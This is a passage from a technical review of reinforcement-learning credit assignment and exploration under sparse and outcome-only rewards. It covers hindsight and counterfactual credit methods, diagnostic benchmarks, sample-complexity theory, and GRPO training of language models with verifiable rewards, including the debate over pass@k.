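The hindsight baseline removes the luck and leaves the effect of the key. But Φₜ must not contain information about the action. If it also included whether the door had opened, the baseline would equal the return in every row, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues proved that if Φₜ is independent of the action given the state, the policy update is unbiased and the variance of the advantage estimate is no higher than before.

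To find such information, one network takes the whole episode as input and produces Φₜ, and a second network predicts the action from Φₜ. Training adjusts the first network to make Φₜ useful for predicting the return, with a penalty if Φₜ helps the second network predict the action. AlphaStar used a hand-picked form of the same idea by giving its value function information about the opponent's side.

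When the apples' rewards varied, the new method learned to open the door quickly and consistently. An ordinary policy-gradient agent with a learned baseline needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80 per cent chance of opening it, and both versions of hindsight credit also did worse than the new method. When every apple was worth 1, the ordinary agent solved the task and the new method matched it.

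The method requires two more networks and a balance between their training goals. In a simpler test with very little noise, it did worse than the ordinary update because Φₜ still contained some information about the action, which led the method to attribute part of the agent's success to luck.

### Credit for the reward itself

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identified a weakness in the state-based form of hindsight credit. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time, and the state shows whether it is carrying the key. When it collects an apple while carrying the key, the probability that it took the key is 1, compared with 0.5 beforehand. The ratio is 2, so taking the key wrongly receives credit for the apple. When it collects an apple without the key, the ratio is 0, and taking the key receives equal blame. These errors cancel on average, but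 they bring back the noise that the method was supposed to remove.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that the method reduces to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Machine C would meet this condition if its state listed all the pulls so far. Every pull the agent made would then have a ratio of 2, including the nine that do not matter.

Their own method, COCOA, asks how an action changed the chance of the reward, not of the exact state in which it arrived:

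w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

u can be the size of the reward or a learned description of the object that gave it. The agent collects apples equally well with or without the key, so w is 0 for apples. For the door's reward, w is 1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it.

The team tested COCOA on a one-dimensional version of key-to-door with a distance of 100 between key and door. The task was small enough for the team to calculate the ratios exactly. With the exact ratios, COCOA learned almost immediately, while hindsight credit did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than the other methods when networks had to estimate the ratios. This is unusually good evidence because the exact calculation tests the formula without errors from a network's estimates. However, the task was simple, and the team built it to isolate credit assignment.

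The version of COCOA based on reward size can confuse rewards of equal size. It did worse when an apple could be worth as much as the treasure behind the door, while the version based on learned descriptions still did well. If every state gives a slightly different reward, the original problem returns. Inaccurate ratios also bias the update.

### Why successes have to come first

None of these methods can teach the agent to pick up the key until it has opened the door at least once. Before then, RUDDER's network has no data linking the key to a higher return, and value transport has no value to send back. The synthetic return for the key is zero, and COCOA has no examples of the door's reward to learn from. On Machine A, an agent using any of these methods would take as long as a random agent to reach its first success.

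Hung and colleagues report that their agent at first picked up the key by chance in a small share of episodes. RUDDER stores episodes with unexpected rewards and trains on them more often, and the RUDDER paper suggests adding human demonstrations if exploration finds too few such episodes. Pignatelli and colleagues cite several studies in which standard algorithms learned little from a few isolated successes but improved greatly when they replayed those successes more often.

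State-based hindsight credit is a partial exception because it can learn which actions lead to which states from failed episodes, before the first reward arrives. The reward-size version of COCOA gives up this advantage to reduce noise. Meulemans and colleagues expect the ratios to be especially difficult to learn when rewards are sparse, and suggest using a model of the environment to generate extra experience.

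### Use since 2023

None of these methods replaced TD learning or generalized advantage estimation in common use. Each requires at least one more model, and their clearest gains came on tasks designed to require them. On Pong, for example, synthetic returns made no difference.

Work on these ideas has continued since 2023. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the return among all the steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds to a group. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives credit only to steps it identifies as decisive. In small tasks, it finds these steps by counting how often events occur. This avoids the learned models used by Mesnard's method and COCOA, but is less general. Researchers have also adapted hindsight and counterfactual credit to language-model agents, though *From Reasoning to Agentic* cautions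 that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish luck from cause.

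## Separating the obstacles and measuring how they interact, 2019 to 2026

A score of zero on a task with an outcome reward does not show whether the agent never succeeded or succeeded several times and learned nothing from it. From 2019, researchers built tests that increase only one difficulty at a time, and theorists worked out how much harder learning becomes when the agent sees only the final result.

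### Tasks that grow in one direction

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes bsuite, a set of small experiments for diagnosing agents. Most experiments target one ability and come in a range of sizes or noise levels, so researchers can see where an agent starts to fail. Running the team's version of DQN on the whole suite cost less than six dollars.

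In deep sea, the main exploration task, the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. Each step to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and an agent that moves right at every step receives a reward of 1 at the end. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. A random agent succeeds once in 2ᴺ episodes on average, or about once in a quadrillion at N = 50. Learning from the small penalties lowers the chance of success further, because the agent learns to go left.

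Deep sea looks like Machine A, except that many paths lead to the same cell. A 50 × 50 grid has only 2,500 cells, so an agent that heads for actions it has not tried can test both actions in every cell within 5,000 episodes. Paths in Machine A do not share cells, so a search strategy helps little there.

Of three agents run for 10,000 episodes on grids up to N = 50, only Bootstrapped DQN solved the large ones. It trains several value networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty in its value estimates. ("Bootstrapped" here refers to statistical resampling, not to updating one estimate from another.) It needed at least ten networks to solve the large grids, and thirty did little better than ten.

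The suite also has tasks for credit assignment. In "umbrella length", only the first decision matters, and a long chain of irrelevant events follows it, much as in Machine C. Another task tests whether the agent discounts too steeply. DQN did quite well on these tasks and extremely poorly on exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, which modifies DQN to improve exploration, did far better on exploration and about the same on everything else. This is good evidence that the tasks separate exploration from credit assignment.

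Osband and colleagues intended the small tasks to help explain results on larger ones. If a team improves its agent's exploration and sees no gain on a large, compute-intensive game, either the agent does not explore better, or exploration was not what limited its performance. A quick run on the small tasks can distinguish these cases. The team might find, for instance, that the agent fails to assign credit over more than 20 steps.

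One of their tasks, "memory length", shows how easily the categories can be confused. The agent sees a signal at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. An agent with a recurrent network managed this for up to 30 steps but fell to chance beyond that, because its training carried information back through the network for exactly 30 steps. The paper's appendix lists the task as a test of credit assignment, but it requires hardly any, because only the last action affects the reward and the reward follows immediately.

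### Memory length and credit length

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) made this distinction precise in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* The memory length of a task is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and the next observation as well as the full history would. They proved that some optimal policy uses only those observations. The credit length is the smallest n for which the next n rewards add up to more, on average, after the best action than after any worse one, measured in the situation where this n is largest.

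They then built two mazes that differ by a single step. In both, the agent walks down a long corridor to a junction, where one of two arms holds the goal, and it loses a little reward whenever it falls behind schedule. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which arm is correct and has to remember this for the whole episode, but any wrong move in the corridor lowers its reward at once, so the credit length is 1. In the active maze, the agent has to take one step left from the start, away from the goal, to see which arm is correct. This step increases its reward only at the end of the episode, so the credit length equals the length of the episode.

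Ni and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of network, transformers and the older LSTMs, ten times at each length.

| | Passive maze | Active maze |
|---|---|---|
| Must remember the sign | yes | yes |
| Must learn that reading the sign pays | no | yes |
| LSTM agents | began to fail at 250 steps | failed at 250 steps |
| Transformer agents | succeeded up to 1,500 steps | failed at 250 steps |

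Transformers helped at medium credit lengths of around 100 steps. Adding layers improved results at that length but not at 250 steps, and four layers were no better than two. The same pattern appeared in a version of the key-to-door task.

These results point to credit assignment by elimination, since the transformer agents had enough memory to solve the passive maze and they reached the junction in the active one. The design is strong, but exploration plays a slightly larger role than Ni and colleagues suggest. Reading the sign does not increase the agent's reward until it has learned to act on the sign at the junction, and it can learn this only in episodes where it happened to read the sign. The networks were also small and trained from scratch.

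The credit length is about 500 for Machine B and 10 for both Machine A and Machine C, so it measures delay. It doesn't distinguish a task where success is rare from one where success is mostly luck, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores noise in the rewards along the way. They also found that many standard tests combine long memory with long credit assignment, so it is hard to tell why an agent fails one.

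### How few successes are enough

Pignatelli and colleagues suggest using their division between finding successes and learning from them to decide which of the two failed. If the agent's experience contains some minimum share of successful episodes, exploration has done its job, and any remaining failure is due to poor credit assignment. They write this minimum as

G_min = |C*| / |C|

where C is the set of episodes the agent has collected and C* the successful ones among them. Nobody knows the value of G_min for the standard methods, but if researchers could measure it, they could rank credit methods by it.

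The slot machines show why a method is unlikely to have a single minimum that holds for every task. On Machine A, an agent can repeat its first success forever, so one success in 1,024 episodes is enough. On Machine C, a random agent succeeds in half its episodes but still needs a couple of hundred episodes to learn. The minimum depends on how much of a success is due to luck, so comparisons between methods make sense only on the same task.

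Machine A also shows the cycle that Pignatelli and colleagues describe, in which better credit assignment leads to more successes, which lead to better credit assignment. Suppose a policy has one weight per pull and starts with a 0.5 probability of making each pull correctly. Its chance of completing the ten-pull sequence is 1 in 1,024. After one success, a policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of each correct pull to 0.512, which raises the chance of completing the sequence to about 1 in 800. With a learning rate of 1, each probability rises to 0.62. The second success then takes about 115 episodes on average and the third about 32, compared with 1,024 for the first, so most of the time goes into finding the first success.

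The same large learning rate would be a poor choice on Machine C. After one lucky win, the agent would shift all ten probabilities by the same amount, including those of the nine idle pulls, and in 40 per cent of wins it would shift the first pull's probability the wrong way. An agent should learn all it can from rare successes but be cautious about lucky ones, and in a new task it does not know which kind it is getting.

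### How much an action reveals about the return

In 2021, Dilip Arumugam and colleagues proposed a measure of sparsity that counts information instead of rewards. As Pignatelli and colleagues present it, a task is sparse if the quantity

max_π E[ D_KL( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ]

is small. Z is the return, P(Z | s) is the distribution of returns from a state, and P(Z | s, a) is the distribution once the action is known as well. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are the same. The expectation is an average over the states and actions that a policy visits, and the maximum runs over all policies. In plain terms, the measure asks how much an agent could learn about its return by knowing which action it took.

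A constant penalty per step, like the one in Taxi, adds nothing to this measure. The table gives the measure in bits for the three machines, summed over an episode. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| | Random policy | Most informative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A (rare success) | 0.011 | 1 |
| Machine B (delay) | 1 | 1 |
| Machine C (luck) | 0.029 | 0.029 |

For a random policy, Machines A and C look almost equally sparse, but for different reasons, both of which Pignatelli and colleagues identify. Either few action sequences reach the goal, or chance events outweigh the effect of the actions. Machine B is not sparse at all by this measure, because its one choice determines the outcome, however late that outcome arrives.

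The definition uses the maximum, shown in the right-hand column, which separates Machines A and C. An agent that already plays nine correct pulls and guesses the tenth learns one bit from each episode of Machine A, while no policy can learn more than 0.029 bits per episode from Machine C. The scarcity in Machine A disappears as the agent improves, but the luck in Machine C remains. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is for a beginner, whose figures are in the left-hand column.

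### What seeing only the total costs

Theorists have studied the narrower question of how many more episodes an agent needs when it sees only the total reward at the end of each episode, rather than each step's reward as it comes.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the answer can be "not many more". Their bound on the number of episodes is of the order of

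C_cov d H³ / ε²

Here H is the number of steps, ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, and d measures the complexity of the functions the agent uses to model values and rewards. The coverability, C_cov, measures how widely policies can spread across states and actions. It is the smallest C for which one fixed pool of data can contain every state-action pair, at every step, at least 1/C times as often as any policy would produce it. If all policies pass through the same few states, C_cov is small.

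The algorithm looks for a value function and a reward model that together fit the episode totals seen so far, favouring those that predict the highest total reward. It then runs episodes that follow the resulting policy for the first step, the first two steps, and so on, and switch to a fixed reference policy for the remaining steps. Two episodes that switch one step apart differ only in which policy chose the action at that step, so their totals contain information about single steps. Chen and colleagues also show that the value function and reward model must be fitted together. An agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck, never collecting the data that would correct the model.

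Their bound is larger than the best comparable one for visible step rewards by a factor of about H. How useful it is in practice depends on the coverability, C_cov. In deep sea with N = 50, coverability is at most 100, because each row has 50 cells and two actions. In Machine A, it is 1,024, one for each sequence, and doubles with every extra pull. The theorem therefore guarantees fast learning on deep sea but not on Machine A.

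In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also prove a much less encouraging result for tasks with only two steps, in which the agent knows in advance how its actions lead from state to state. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the agent sees the reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially with d when it sees only the total. The proof shows that the agent then faces a problem known to be exponentially hard, in which almost every choice gives the same feedback unless it is already close to the right one. Two steps is hardly a delay, so the difficulty comes entirely from adding the two rewards together, which hides what the separate rewards would have shown about which way to search.

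These results concern agents that collect their own data. When the data are fixed, exploration is no longer a problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Jia and colleagues showed in 2025 that outcome rewards are then statistically equivalent to step rewards, provided the data cover what every policy might do. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) gave an algorithm that needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded episodes for a task of length H if the data cover the best policy well, and they proved that no algorithm can do better. With visible step rewards the figure is H³/ε², so doubling the length of the task multiplies the data needed by 16 instead of 8 when step rewards are hidden.

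The hardest case in the proof is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so it requires no exploration. A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. To come within ε of the best total over H steps, the agent has to detect differences of about ε/H at each step. The observed total lies between 0 and H and only has to be right on average, so it can be as noisy as an all-or-nothing prize of H points, such as a win or loss at the end of a long game. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to difference, which is (H ÷ (ε/H))², or H⁴/ε².

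Ren and Xie then drop the assumption that the outcome is a sum. If an episode succeeds only when every step is right, any method that learns from fixed data may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, where H is the number of steps. Their bound implies that getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes more than 256 recorded episodes for 10 steps and more than 262,144 for 20, even though each single action appears in the data about half the time.

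This is consistent with the mild H⁴ scaling, because the theorems guarantee fast learning only when the outcome breaks up into parts that the agent can learn one at a time. Machine A needs an exponential number of episodes whichever way its state is described. If the state lists all earlier pulls, the reward is an ordinary sum, with a 1 at the last step of the right sequence, but the agent has to cover 1,024 combinations. If the state is only the number of the pull, the two actions per step are easy to cover, but the reward is no longer a sum of separate contributions.

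### A bonus, a shaping reward and both together

*Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) compared ways of helping the agent. Its method, EXPLORS, combines an exploration bonus with a shaping reward that the agent learns from its own successes. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, studied rewards that rely on a designer's knowledge.

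The paper's theorem concerns an agent in a row of positions, starting with n₁ positions to its right and n₂ to its left. Stepping off the right end earns a reward of 1, stepping off the left end earns 0, and both return the agent to the start. The table gives the paper's results for the number of steps the agent takes to learn the best policy. The last column uses the sizes from the paper's experiments, n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

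| Help | Cost according to the theorem | For n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) | at least 524,288 |
| Shaping reward alone | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus alone | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The bonus sends the agent to the right end, then to the left end because the right has become familiar, then back again. The agent finds the reward on its first or second trip. But it updates each value only from the next one, so every visit to the reward extends what it has learned by a single position, and the learned values take 20 round trips of 62 steps to reach the start. With a shaping reward alone, the agent learns the whole route from its first success, but it has to reach the reward by chance first. With both the bonus and the shaping reward, one sweep in each direction is enough to learn the route.

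However, the two exponential figures are wrong. The proof adds up the chances of reaching the goal in 20 steps, 22 steps and so on, but counts only one path of each length when there are many. An agent that moves at random in this row follows an ordinary random walk. It leaves by the right end in 41 of 61 attempts, and an attempt lasts about 820 steps, so the first success takes about 1,220 steps on average. The agent needs about the same number of steps with a shaping reward alone. With no help, it needs 20 such successes, each from a slightly shorter distance, which takes about 11,700 steps in total. The exponential figures would be right in a task like deep sea, where a single wrong step rules out success.

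The corrected figures still support the main point. The bonus or the shaping reward alone cuts training time to about a tenth, and together they cut it to less than a hundredth. The bonus reduces the time to each success, the shaping reward reduces the number of successes needed, and total training time is roughly the product of the two. When one factor is already small, reducing it further helps little, which may be why the same method can seem very effective on one task and useless on another.

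The theorem leaves out some real difficulties by assuming that the learner knows where each action leads and that its bonus affects only its choice of actions, not its value estimates. The experiments were more realistic, with episodes in the row of positions limited to 40 steps, so that a random agent earns the reward about once in 1,500 episodes. Over 30,000 episodes and 20 runs, the combination beat each kind of help alone.

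Devidze and colleagues also placed a small distracting reward, worth a hundredth of the real one, closer to the start or easier to earn. In a task where the agent had to fetch the correct one of ten keys, it then did worse with learned shaping rewards and no bonus than with neither. The shaping rewards led the agent to pursue the small reward it had found first. Better credit assignment reinforces whatever solution exploration has found so far, even a mediocre one.

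### How the obstacles affect one another

The most basic interaction is that when successes are rare, credit assignment has little to learn from unless the method has another source of information. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a separate model estimates whether each step of a language-model agent made progress in a household task. In one group, all eight attempts failed, so the outcome gave almost no reason to prefer one step to another. The model still rated opening the fridge and taking the potato well above steps that achieved nothing. Across all groups in the first round of training in which every attempt failed, steps where the agent went somewhere new or handled an object made up a fifth of the total but nearly all of the top-rated tenth. These scores are process rewards, and they help exploration as much as credit assignment.

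Bonuses can make credit assignment harder because they are rewards too, and the agent has to work out which actions earned them. Suppose an agent at Machine C also receives bonuses whose total per episode varies independently of the levers, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of its return rises from 0.25 to 1.25, so it needs about 500 pulls of each lever to learn what it could have learned from 100 without the bonuses. The apples in the key-to-door task add variance in the same way. Bonuses also shrink during training, so value estimates based on earlier bonuses become too high. Separate estimates for bonuses and points, as in random network distillation and Agent57, limit these problems.

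The discount factor also affects exploration. An agent that follows a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, gets 0.05 for a state it has visited 400 times and 1 for a state it reaches for the first time. But if the new state is 300 steps away and γ = 0.99, its bonus is worth only 0.049 now, and the agent does better by staying where it is. At γ = 0.999, the same bonus is worth 0.74. A short horizon can therefore look like a lack of curiosity when the agent has a bonus to pursue but discounts it too heavily.

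*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained only to maximise reward, with no exploration bonus, began to seek information if the task had a recurring structure and they could remember earlier experience. In some cases they did so even when they ignored all future rewards. In longer and more complex tasks, they needed a discount factor above zero and a longer horizon. This makes sense because gathering information means giving up some immediate reward for reward later. An agent that cannot connect an action with a distant reward has no reason to explore for that reward, just as the agents in Ni and colleagues' active maze had no reason to read the sign.

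Despite these connections, *From Reasoning to Agentic* finds that methods for language models still treat credit assignment and exploration as independent problems. The survey suggests that an agent should explore most where it is least sure which action deserves credit. It also raises the question of whether to use a fixed amount of computing on many attempts with crude credit or on fewer attempts with precise credit, and conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as episodes grow longer. That fits Ren and Xie's result, in which the disadvantage of seeing only the total reward grows with the horizon. It would not hold for a task like Machine A, where precise credit is useless until the agent has made enough attempts to succeed once.

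*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) tries to address exploration and credit assignment together. Its method, EAPO, uses the model's uncertainty at each point in a text to decide how much credit that point receives. It strengthens successes the model did not expect and corrects failures the model keeps repeating, so that training does not only make the model surer of what it already does. The paper reports better results on reasoning tasks than methods designed to promote exploration, with more varied answers and a wider range of problems solved. The method depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches the importance of each decision, and a model can be unsure about wording that does not affect the answer.

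## Language models rewarded only for correct answers, 2024 to 2026

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model works on a mathematics problem, each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the whole solution is one episode. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, it runs a set of tests on the model's code instead. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained this way on a large scale.

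Language models can learn from a reward given only for correct answers because they have already learned from human text, so some of their first attempts are right. An agent that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, which makes the task much harder than Machine A. Full solutions can be far longer than ten tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that one model's solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, averaged about 23,000 tokens.

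### Group-relative policy optimization

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same question.
2. A program gives each solution a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage.
4. The update makes every token of a solution more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

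The advantage of solution i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, so GRPO needs no value function.

Suppose one solution out of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct solution has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If seven are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The rarer result always has the larger effect per solution. If all eight results are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

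The quantity that training maximises is

(1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising a correct solution's probability by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further, which prevents one batch from changing the model too much. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref.

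The usual alternative was PPO, which estimates advantages with a value network about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting the final reward from a partial solution is nearly impossible, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO with λ = 0.95, a common default for generalized advantage estimation, did much worse than GRPO, but with λ = 1 it did nearly as well. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.006 in a token's advantage estimate, so the estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value network.

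### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human examples would limit exploration. Their prompt specified only that the model should write its reasoning before its answer. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Because of this formatting reward, a group of wrong answers could still produce an update, but the update taught only the format.

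The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when the team took the most common of several answers. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although none of this was directly rewarded. Part of the gain came from doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both solution length and accuracy jumped.

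When a correct solution includes a long detour, GRPO reinforces the detour along with the useful steps. Training relies on averaging out such errors over millions of episodes.

### Pretraining as exploration

If a model solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The table gives this probability for two group sizes. The last column gives the most information, in bits, that one result can carry.

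| Success rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 | Bits per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.01 |

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the model has to write about 1,000 solutions, in 125 groups of eight, to get one group it can learn from. It learns as little from a question it answers correctly 99 per cent of the time as from one it answers correctly 1 per cent of the time.

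DeepSeek-R1-Zero started in the useful part of this range. If every question had a success rate of 15.6 per cent, 93 per cent of its groups of 16 answers would have included at least one correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, but the model can answer some easy ones correctly from the first step, and what it learns from them can raise its success rate on harder ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise credit pretraining with steering the model towards reasonable responses that can earn a reward.

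DeepSeek's failures support this view. The team first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their solutions tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size was not the only factor, though. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME after such training, compared with 7.9 per cent for its ordinary instruction-following version.

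The team also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of R1-Zero's reasoning may have come from those models. Qwen2-Math-7B is also useful evidence because it came out before o1 and could not have copied its reasoning.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

The same dependence on pretraining may limit what the model can discover. Yue and colleagues point out that a solution unlike anything in the pretraining data will usually be nonsense and receive no reward, so training keeps steering the model back towards familiar solutions. They asked whether the trained model ever learns to solve problems that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could not.

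They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. If the trained model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second, pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found something similar when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All figures are percentages.

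| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

At the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer test problems than the base model when each was given 256 attempts per problem. The last 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems.

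The pattern also appeared in code and in problems with images, and five other training algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the base model also solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the 25 problems. Their claim that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions has weaker support, because it rests partly on an analysis of two AIME problems. They found that distillation, which here meant training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, did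 raise pass@k throughout. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could overtake the base model.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a long run, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. These gains are large, but both sides of the debate expect pass@1 to rise. The puzzles and code tasks gave partial credit, so the biggest gain did not come from a reward of 0 or 1. ProRL, which is on the same side of the debate as *Scaling Up RL*, reported that prolonged training expanded what a model could solve on puzzles where its base model did poorly.

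Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested models on a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. They based the language on an old puzzle game about sorting robots. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Its average success rate was therefore probably below 0.03 per cent.

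Plain GRPO made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, and almost no programs passed every test. The team switched back to a reward of 1 only for passing all the tests. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

The model may have had some successes to learn from even during the long wait, since each step included 768 attempts and a success rate of just 0.5 per cent would give about four correct programs. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it almost never did before, but the model needed partial credit, a form of shaping reward, to reach its first successes. The trained models also handled harder and recombined versions of familiar problems well, but did poorly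 on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Evidence from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, questioned whether a falling pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but still makes the model's solutions less varied. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of training groups with at least seven correct solutions out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent. On two harder test sets, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6.

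Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number that it could solve before. Chance explains some of these changes. An unchanged model with a true success rate of 0.2 per cent on a problem has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in the next 256.

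Their second test avoids that difficulty. They trained only on questions where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the harder test sets rose above the base model's. GRPO could not have learned from these questions, because its advantages would all be zero. The team instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so every update made the attempted solutions less likely and left more probability for others. The result shows that reinforcement learning need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence that the model learned new reasoning, because more varied attempts would also raise pass@256.

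*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a common wrong approach to such a problem before the model samples the rare correct one. This fits the group calculation, in which 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no success when the success rate is 1 per cent.

Two other studies from 2026 support the view that training mostly raises the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, though both relied on easy questions from GSM8K. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 per cent on a single attempt. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, but 2,000 further training steps also brought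 a modest gain in reasoning.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. They concluded that the knowledge was already in the model, and found that its internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training. But the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

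Training with a plain reward of 0 or 1 seems mainly to raise the success rate on problems the base model can sometimes solve. It also adds some solutions that were previously too rare to observe, though further training on problems the model has already mastered can hide those gains. Part of the dispute is about words, since no finite number of failures proves that a success rate is zero. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the results may differ for larger models.

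### When every attempt fails

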